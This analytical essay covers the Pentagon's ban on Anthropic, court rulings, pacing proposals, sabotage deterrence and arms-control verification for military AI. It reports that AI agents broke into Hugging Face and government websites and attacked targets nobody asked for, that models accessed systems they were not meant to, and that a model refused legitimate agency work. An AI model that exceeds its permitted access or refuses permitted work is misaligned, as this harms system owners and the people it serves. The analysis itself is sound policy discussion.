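Much of the California case concerned how Claude works. Michael warned in a memo that Anthropic could disable or alter the model during a war. Anthropic gave evidence, which the government did not dispute, that the model it hands over does not change. Anthropic cannot then see what users ask, alter the model or shut it down. The Pentagon and cloud companies test each new version before anyone uses it.

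As a fallback, the government argued that Anthropic might hide something harmful in a future version of its software. Judge Rita Lin answered that many software suppliers could do that, and that Anthropic differed only in having questioned the Pentagon and argued with it in public. She ruled that the government had punished the company for its speech and had not given it a chance to respond first, but she rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

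In Washington, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao gave more weight to how little anyone can know about a model. At a hearing in May, Katsas said the current model hardly mattered because the AI the Pentagon would need three months later would be "totally different", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported.

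In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), two of the three D.C. Circuit judges upheld the Pentagon's decision. They found "ample support" for its view that Claude was a security risk, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). They also held that balancing the risks of new technology was Hegseth's responsibility, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The third judge, Karen Henderson, dissented, having called the ban a "spectacular overreach" at the hearing.

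Katsas had a good point, since testing today's version of a model reveals little about the next one. But this is true of every supplier's models, as the government conceded in California. If the Pentagon cannot tell whether a model has a hidden fault, it needs more and better testing of all suppliers' models, and banning one company does not make faults easier to detect.

In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. By 20 November, the full court had not announced whether it would take the case. Morse (2026) predicted that day, in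 *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that it probably would. The full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### The lag that a ban can create

Hegseth considers slowness the greater danger, yet the ban on Anthropic's products took a leading model away from forces already using it. In early March the Pentagon ordered its offices to remove the products within 180 days. In mid-July the Air Force told many of the largest military contractors to remove them from software for weapons and control systems by 1 September, or risk losing all their Pentagon business. Within a month it told the contractors to disregard the instruction for now, according to *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026).

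The instructions did not become much clearer afterwards. Curi (2026) reported in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* that a senior Pentagon official had reaffirmed the ban in early September despite comments by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. After the appeals ruling, lawyers advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. Trade associations had already told the California court that their members were having to re-engineer what they sold to the government. Removing a model, and perhaps later restoring it, takes time that engineers could otherwise use to improve weapons.

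The National Security Agency (NSA), the part of the Pentagon that handles electronic spying and defends military networks, kept using Anthropic's technology. Its senior officials argued that finding and patching weaknesses in the Pentagon's systems would be far harder without Mythos, a powerful model that Anthropic announced in April. The agency was also testing whether Mythos could break into well-protected foreign networks. One former senior official said that giving it up would have been "unilateral disarmament".

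The exception is hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage, because a saboteur could do great damage with a tool that searches military networks for flaws. A defender of the ban could reply that the NSA, unlike an ordinary contractor, has unusually good experts who can supervise Mythos closely. But that would be a better argument for strict conditions on where the Pentagon uses Anthropic's models than for a general ban.

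How much the ban slowed the armed forces depends on the gap between Claude and its best replacement, and on how long it takes to switch. By June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for its classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). An official said that the armed forces had never lost access to the most advanced AI, and that the Pentagon had recently installed a version of Google's Gemini within four days of its release. The loss is probably small for office work and summaries of intelligence, but it could be serious for hacking, where the NSA resisted the ban.

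Switching also creates safety risks, because much of what officers have learned about Claude's mistakes won't apply to its replacement, and four days gives testers little time to check the new system.

### Eight suppliers and weaker limits

The Pentagon cleared eight AI companies, instead of one, for its most secret networks. This was a sensible answer to its complaint, since no single company can now hold up an operation by withholding its model. But it also makes any one company's limits easier to avoid. Hegseth used this argument in February, when he told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns.

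Suppose each supplier is 90% likely to insist on a particular limit. If the Pentagon has only one supplier, the limit has a 90% chance of surviving. If it has eight that decide independently, that chance falls to 0.9^8, or about 43%, because the Pentagon needs only one to give way. Real companies watch each other, so their decisions are not independent. One company's refusal to drop the limit might encourage others to refuse, or give them a chance to win the contract.

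The second seems to have happened here, at least partly. Within hours of the ban, OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon. The deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei called "safety theater" in a leaked message to his staff. Amodei runs a rival company, so he is not neutral. If OpenAI's layer can block a request, it restricts the Pentagon more than Anthropic's terms did, because those were only contractual promises. The other newcomers have presumably accepted "any lawful use", since Hegseth's strategy requires it in every AI contract.

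Trump's June memorandum on AI in national security increased the pressure. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) describes two of its demands:

- Contracts must ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially change an AI system that the government relies on.
- Agencies must, as far as the law allows, end contracts with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" contrary to the memorandum's policies.

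The first demand is reasonable, and Claude already met it, according to Anthropic's undisputed account. It protects a commander if a supplier changes its mind, without punishing anyone for disagreeing. The second demand gives companies a reason to keep quiet about a model's weaknesses, even though they usually know them best. Anthropic estimated that the ban could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026, and 38 people who work at major AI companies warned the California court that such penalties would discourage professional debate about misuse.

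The dispute is some of the better evidence that competition weakens limits on military AI, but the competitors were American companies seeking the same customer. A government with no foreign rival could also have played them off against each other. China matters mainly because Hegseth presents his whole strategy, including the rule on lawful use, as part of a race.

### Whether the limits made operations safer

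Anthropic could not enforce its two limits or see whether the Pentagon was breaking them. This weakens Hegseth's complaint that the limits gave the company a veto, but it also made them a poor safeguard, because they could work only if officials obeyed the contract or feared a lawsuit.

There is little sign that the two disputed limits weakened any operation. The court's order mentions one case in which Claude refused legitimate government work, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. The agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and its built-in safeguards, not the disputed limits, blocked some of the agency's requests. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. American forces then fought the war with Iran, apparently while both limits were still in their terms of use. Since people approved the targets, the limit on autonomous weapons probably never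 applied.

For the same reason, nobody can show that the limits saved a life. They covered weapons that may become common later, but not software that suggests targets to a person, which is how American forces used Claude in Iran. Anthropic left that use, the most dangerous at present, to the Pentagon's own checks. If AI did contribute to the strike on the school in Minab, it did so through a use that Anthropic permitted.

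Three kinds of evidence would help to settle the question:

- a record of each mission that a supplier's terms delayed or prevented, and what the delay cost
- error rates for the same model when it chooses targets alone and when a person reviews its choices, measured in exercises
- accident reports that state which model was in use and what its contract allowed

The Pentagon could collect the second kind now without putting anyone at risk. If Claude made no more errors alone than with a reviewer, and few in either case, Anthropic would lose its main reason for the limit on weapons. That result would not affect its case on surveillance, because the problem there is that Congress wrote the law before the technology existed, and a more accurate model would make the monitoring more effective.

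## Proposals for keeping a lead while limiting the race

Anthropic's limits covered two uses of one company's models, and the Pentagon could avoid them by changing suppliers. Broader proposals would restrain many companies or countries while letting the United States keep a lead. Their supporters disagree mainly about China. Some expect it to continue racing but stay behind, some would restrain it with threats, and others think it would honor an agreement if others could verify its compliance.

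### Using a lead to buy time

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Anthropic's chief executive took up the phrase that September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which gave two reasons for slowing down. One was recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, perhaps faster than people can learn to control it. The other was an incident that summer in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

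The essay proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators roughly the access its own employees have, much as some bank supervisors work inside banks.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on speed, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones and take the problem of checking compliance seriously.

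*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned this into an outline for an American law. Its most specific proposal would make a company wait "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially" before using a much stronger new model to improve future ones (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version, which could grow longer over time, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026).

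The plan assumes that China will keep racing but is far enough behind that the United States can give up some of its lead. This is the same reasoning as in the formal models, where a larger lead lets the leader take more precautions.

The wait would do little for the safety of military AI in the short run, because it restricts only a company's use of its new model for AI research. The company could still sell the model immediately, and Hegseth's strategy requires troops to have it within 30 days of release. Officers could therefore be using the model to plan strikes before the wait is over.

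### How much of a six-month lead the wait would use

A single wait of 60 to 90 days would use up about a third to a half of a six-month lead if all research stopped. The actual loss would be smaller because the company could continue its research with its previous model, which is only slightly weaker. But the wait would apply to every big new model, so the lost time would add up.

Lifland estimated the overall effect of a waiting period, as did Gould and Bostock (2026) in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. Both analyses use the AI Futures Project's model of how AI speeds up AI research, so they are not independent.

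| Wait | Milestone delayed | Delay | Share of a six-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) | 37 days | 20% |
| 60 days | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) | 126 days | 69% |
| 60–90 days | AI that fully automates AI research (Lifland) | About 2 months | About 33% |
| 60–90 days | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | 3.5–5 months | 58–83% |

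A 60-day wait would therefore leave about two months of a six-month lead by the time superintelligence arrived. If the lead is four months, as Epoch AI estimated for early 2026, a 126-day delay would erase it.

These shares hold only if China keeps advancing at its old speed. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (2026), tilmanr and Schaeffer point out that Chinese models owe part of their ability to American ones, through distillation, smuggled chips and espionage. Suppose a third of China's progress depends on American progress and slows with it. The 126-day delay would then shorten the lead by only 84 days, or 46% of six months. Nobody has measured the real proportion, though it matters more here than the exact length of the lead.

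The bigger problem is that a 60-day wait is too short for what Amodei wants. The September essay argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, and 126 days is about a third of a year. A full year's delay would be twice as long as the six-month lead. Lifland thinks that making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower development, and that the United States can get those years only through a deal with China. He would pause AI research now to show Beijing that Washington is serious, and resume slowly if China clearly intended to race regardless. Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first.

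Parrack offers two reasons to think that a slower pace would lose less time than it seems. The first is that haste also causes delays. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release delayed OpenAI by weeks to months in 2026, and it had to notify more than 100 organisations that its agents might have misbehaved on their systems. A wait that prevented one such episode might save as much time as it took. The second is that the United States could make up lost time. Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast. At that rate, the United States would need about 140 days at full speed to regain 126 days.

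The second argument does not fit the record well. If American research were 1.9 times as fast, the lead should grow by almost a month every month, but Epoch AI's estimate of the lead grew by only about one month between October 2025 and May 2026. Either the speed advantage is much smaller or most of it leaks to China, and in both cases the United States could not count on regaining the time it gave up.

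### Whether an AI company should propose the speed limit

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes the rules on itself to suit its own interests, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Karpf had already criticised Amodei's September essay for nearly the opposite reason in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). Karpf wants regulation and agrees that a commercial race is dangerous, but notes that Anthropic is winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

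The charge has some merit. If every company waits equally long, the leader keeps its lead, and Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would not mean "sacrificing commercial advantage". Small companies would also find evaluators and audits harder to afford. But according to passages quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws and does not want compliance with a federal law to protect companies from lawsuits. A company trying to capture its regulator would normally ask for the opposite on both points.

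The employees who signed the July letter are harder to accuse of self-interest, since many presumably own shares in companies that a slowdown could hurt. A self-interested proposal can still be a good one. The best protection is for someone other than Anthropic to set the length of the wait, and the November essay leaves that to a government agency.

### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argues that a country that tries to pull too far ahead in AI invites attack. The paper calls this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither side will launch a nuclear attack if the other can always retaliate. Schmidt had chaired the commission that in 2021 urged the United States to stay ahead of China.

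It would work as follows:

1. Each state watches its rivals' largest AI projects with spies, hackers and satellites.
2. If a project looks likely to give its owner overwhelming power, a rival secretly sabotages it, for example by having an insider spoil a training run.
3. If that is not enough, the rival openly attacks the data centres or their power supply with cyber weapons.
4. As a last resort it bombs the data centres, or threatens something else that the owner values.
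5. Every government expects this, so none makes a bid for dominance.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang thought that governments were already in roughly this position. They wanted to make it more stable by having states explain in advance how they would respond, build data centres away from cities and let rivals see enough to be reassured. The strategy is attractive because it doesn't require rivals to trust each other. It assumes only that each side can find and damage the other's project, and that each fears a rival's monopoly more than the consequences of an attack.

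Critics, including Jason Ross Arnold in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), doubt that states would detect a dangerous project in time. A satellite can show how big a data centre is, but not whether researchers inside have found a much better training method. If a rival has a 70% chance of noticing in time and its sabotage then has a 70% chance of working, the project still has a 51% chance of succeeding. A government that expects superintelligence to make it invulnerable might accept those odds. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence has never required perfect information. That is true of nuclear deterrence, but a nuclear attack is far easier to detect than a better training method.

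It is also unclear what would justify an attack. The obvious red line is AI that improves itself without people, but Amodei describes recursive self-improvement as "a broad spectrum of activities", which begins with writing routine code. A company could move along that spectrum in steps too small for any one of them to justify a war.

The most serious objection is the danger of escalation. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas this strategy requires someone to attack first, possibly on the soil of a nuclear power. Training runs also fail for ordinary reasons, as OpenAI's did in 2026, and a government that expects sabotage might mistake a software bug for an attack and retaliate. Supporters can answer that secret sabotage gives both sides a chance to back down before either resorts to bombing, and that an unrestrained race would be dangerous too.

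Past sabotage of nuclear programmes gives mixed support for using sabotage to limit an AI race. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Iraq then pursued nuclear weapons in secret and with more money. The Stuxnet computer worm wrecked about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them and went on enriching uranium. These attacks may have delayed both programmes, but they did not persuade either government to give up.

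The strategy also conflicts with pacing. Parrack wants American companies to use a slower pace to protect themselves from spies. If they succeeded, China could no longer see or quietly disrupt their work, and would have to choose between bombing them and doing nothing. The threat is irrelevant to most military AI, because no sane government would risk nuclear war to stop a rival's targeting software.

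### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

- internal controls on a model's abilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks
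- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them again
- a committee of the company's board that receives the reports and makes sure someone fixes the problems

The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. They agreed on their first deadlines with Trump's AI task force on 3 December. Each must have an internal safety team and an outside auditor by 31 December, according to Faisal (2026) in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*. Deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

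The accord requires no action by China. It doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI, so the United States gives up little or none of its lead, but the accord also does little to slow a race. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord's main weakness is that companies face no penalty for missing a deadline. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

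The companies do have their own reasons to comply with the accord. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed incidents in which models accessed systems they were not supposed to, and they could lose customers if it happened again. The signatories also accepted that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. Auditors who have already worked inside the companies would make such a law easier to write and enforce.

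The accord reaches military systems only indirectly. It covers companies that train and deploy frontier models, and the Pentagon uses those models, so an audit might find a fault that also affects Maven. But the six signatories do not include the Pentagon or Palantir, which builds Maven. A general audit of a model will not show whether it ranks targets well when connected to an old intelligence database. The rule on hacking covers models that break into systems "in unintended ways", so it presumably allows the NSA to use models for deliberate hacking.

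Mascellino writes that the auditors report to the company's board, and mentions no duty to inform military customers. The Air Force has complained that suppliers reveal too little about their models, so requiring companies to share the audit reports with the Pentagon would be an easy improvement. The testing rules in the annual defence bill would go further because they would bind the Pentagon directly.

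### What the United States and China have agreed

In Lima on 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This one-sentence statement is the clearest agreement between the United States and China on military AI. Neither side gave up anything by making it, since neither wanted to hand that decision to a machine, and it included no way to verify compliance. It also doesn't cover the software used to detect an incoming attack, so a president who alone decided to launch nuclear weapons because of a false warning from an AI system would still be complying with the agreement.

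Still, each government can cite the statement against its own officials if they propose to automate a launch. Diplomats can also build on it, and a natural next step would be a promise not to launch on an AI warning without confirmation from another source, such as the radars that Petrov consulted in 1983.

The United States and China agreed in May 2026 to open a dialogue on AI. During Xi's state visit to Washington that September, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. The hotline would help with the existing danger of runaway AI agents, though it wouldn't limit either country's military AI. OpenAI's runaway agents got into Australian government websites in 2026. If American agents got into a Chinese military network by accident, Beijing would need to hear quickly that nobody had ordered it and have some reason to believe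 that.

A hotline is useful only if both sides are willing to use it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Supporters of talks can point to the Cold War. While still building more weapons, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 and agreed in 1972 on rules to prevent dangerous encounters between their ships.

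### The military AI summits

Since 2023, governments have met at the REAIM summits on the responsible military use of AI. None of the resulting texts is legally binding.

| Summit | Countries that backed the final text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | About 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, Spain, February 2026 | 35 of the 85 attending | No | No |

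The texts became more specific. In The Hague, governments issued a general call for responsible use, while the 20 principles in A Coruña covered human responsibility for AI weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessments and testing. Reuters reported at the time that the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible limits but do not want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries do.

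The United States and China did not sign the principles, which is fairly good evidence against the hope that rivals will accept restraint. Most of the principles describe what a competent army would do anyway, so signing would have required little change from either country. Countries can still follow such principles without signing them, and a Pentagon directive already requires realistic tests of autonomous weapons. But the Pentagon can waive that policy, so rivals have little reason to be reassured by it.

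### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Negotiators have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. The convention's members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule.

The 128 member states of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons held a review conference in Geneva in November 2026 and failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding text, according to Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. Halfway through the conference, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that Russia held up the agenda on the first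 day and at the end refused to accept the word "negotiate". States agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes the result to Russian and American opposition.

Experts will keep drafting until 2028 and then recommend whether the text should have legal force, according to the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun. Even if every state then agrees, negotiators will have spent two more years on it, while in Ukraine an advantage in drone technology can disappear in six months.

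The supporters could write a treaty elsewhere without the countries that object. Governments did this with landmines in 1997, and many states that never joined still bought and used fewer mines. But in 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland decided to leave the landmine treaty because they feared Russia, which had never joined. A treaty on autonomous weapons without Russia, China and the United States would probably come under the same pressure, and the countries least worried about being attacked would probably be the first to join.

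Like Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons, such a treaty would also leave out the decision-support software that American forces used in Iran.

### Why AI is harder to count than missiles

Countries that distrust each other can still keep an agreement if each can see whether the other is cheating. Under New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, each country could deploy up to 1,550 warheads and carry out up to 18 inspections a year. Missiles can be inspected this way because they are large, take months to build, sit in known places and have serial numbers.

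Limits on military AI are hard to verify. Anyone can copy a program in minutes, and the copies take up almost no physical space. A $50 guidance module can change what a drone does without changing how it looks. Even if an inspector found a drone's software harmless, its owner could install a different version the same day. The same model can also write supply orders and choose targets, so a limit on the model would restrict both.

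Inspectors would also need to see what states most want to hide. Someone who examines a model closely enough to judge it may be able to copy it or learn how to fool it, whereas counting missiles does not show how to build them. Even an honest government may not know what its own model can do, so its declaration would be less reliable than a count of warheads.

### Checks that might work

Chips are the easiest part of AI to check because a few companies make the best ones and big models need many thousands of them. Governments could register each chip when it is made and have it report roughly where it is. To check the location, a trusted server would send the chip a coded message and time the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server, which is precise enough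 to tell Texas from Inner Mongolia. Amodei supports the Chip Security Act, which would require checks of this kind on exported AI chips.

Checking what the chips are doing is more difficult. Yonadav Shavit proposed a method in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023):

1. Chips occasionally record a coded fingerprint of the model they are training.
2. The owner keeps a log of how it trained each large model.
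3. Inspectors pick chips at random and see whether the fingerprints match the log.
4. They rerun small parts of the training to confirm that the log is true.

Inspectors can detect violations by checking a small random sample of chips. If a country used 1% of its registered chips for a forbidden project, inspectors who examined 300 registered chips at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one used for the project. The method fails if the country has enough unregistered chips to run the project, and China already has smuggled chips and a growing chip industry of its own.

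Data centres use so much power and give off so much heat that satellite photographs could reveal a large secret one. But the photographs are not precise enough for enforcing an exact limit, as Epoch AI's highest estimate for Huawei's site in Horinger was almost four times its lowest. Inspectors on the ground could check a limit more precisely. Evaluators inside the companies, as Amodei proposes, could also confirm that a company was observing a waiting period, although China would be unlikely to accept the findings of evaluators chosen only by Americans.

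These checks suit limits on frontier models much better than limits on weapons, most of which run on small chips. Governments could more easily compare how they test weapons than what they have built. They could exchange test standards, invite observers to demonstrations and report accidents, all without handing over a model. American officials did something similar in the 1960s, when they publicly described the coded locks on their nuclear weapons, partly hoping that the Soviet Union would copy them. A Chinese air-defence system that can recognise an airliner is safer for everyone, and the United States would lose little by explaining how it tests for that. However, an observer could not be sure that China fielded the version it had demonstrated.

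Some evidence turns up only after a weapon has been used. Investigators can take the computer out of a crashed drone, as they did with Russia's Lancets, and may be able to tell whether the drone could choose a target without its pilot. Requiring autonomous weapons to record who selected each target would make such investigations more useful, and a missing record would itself be a violation.
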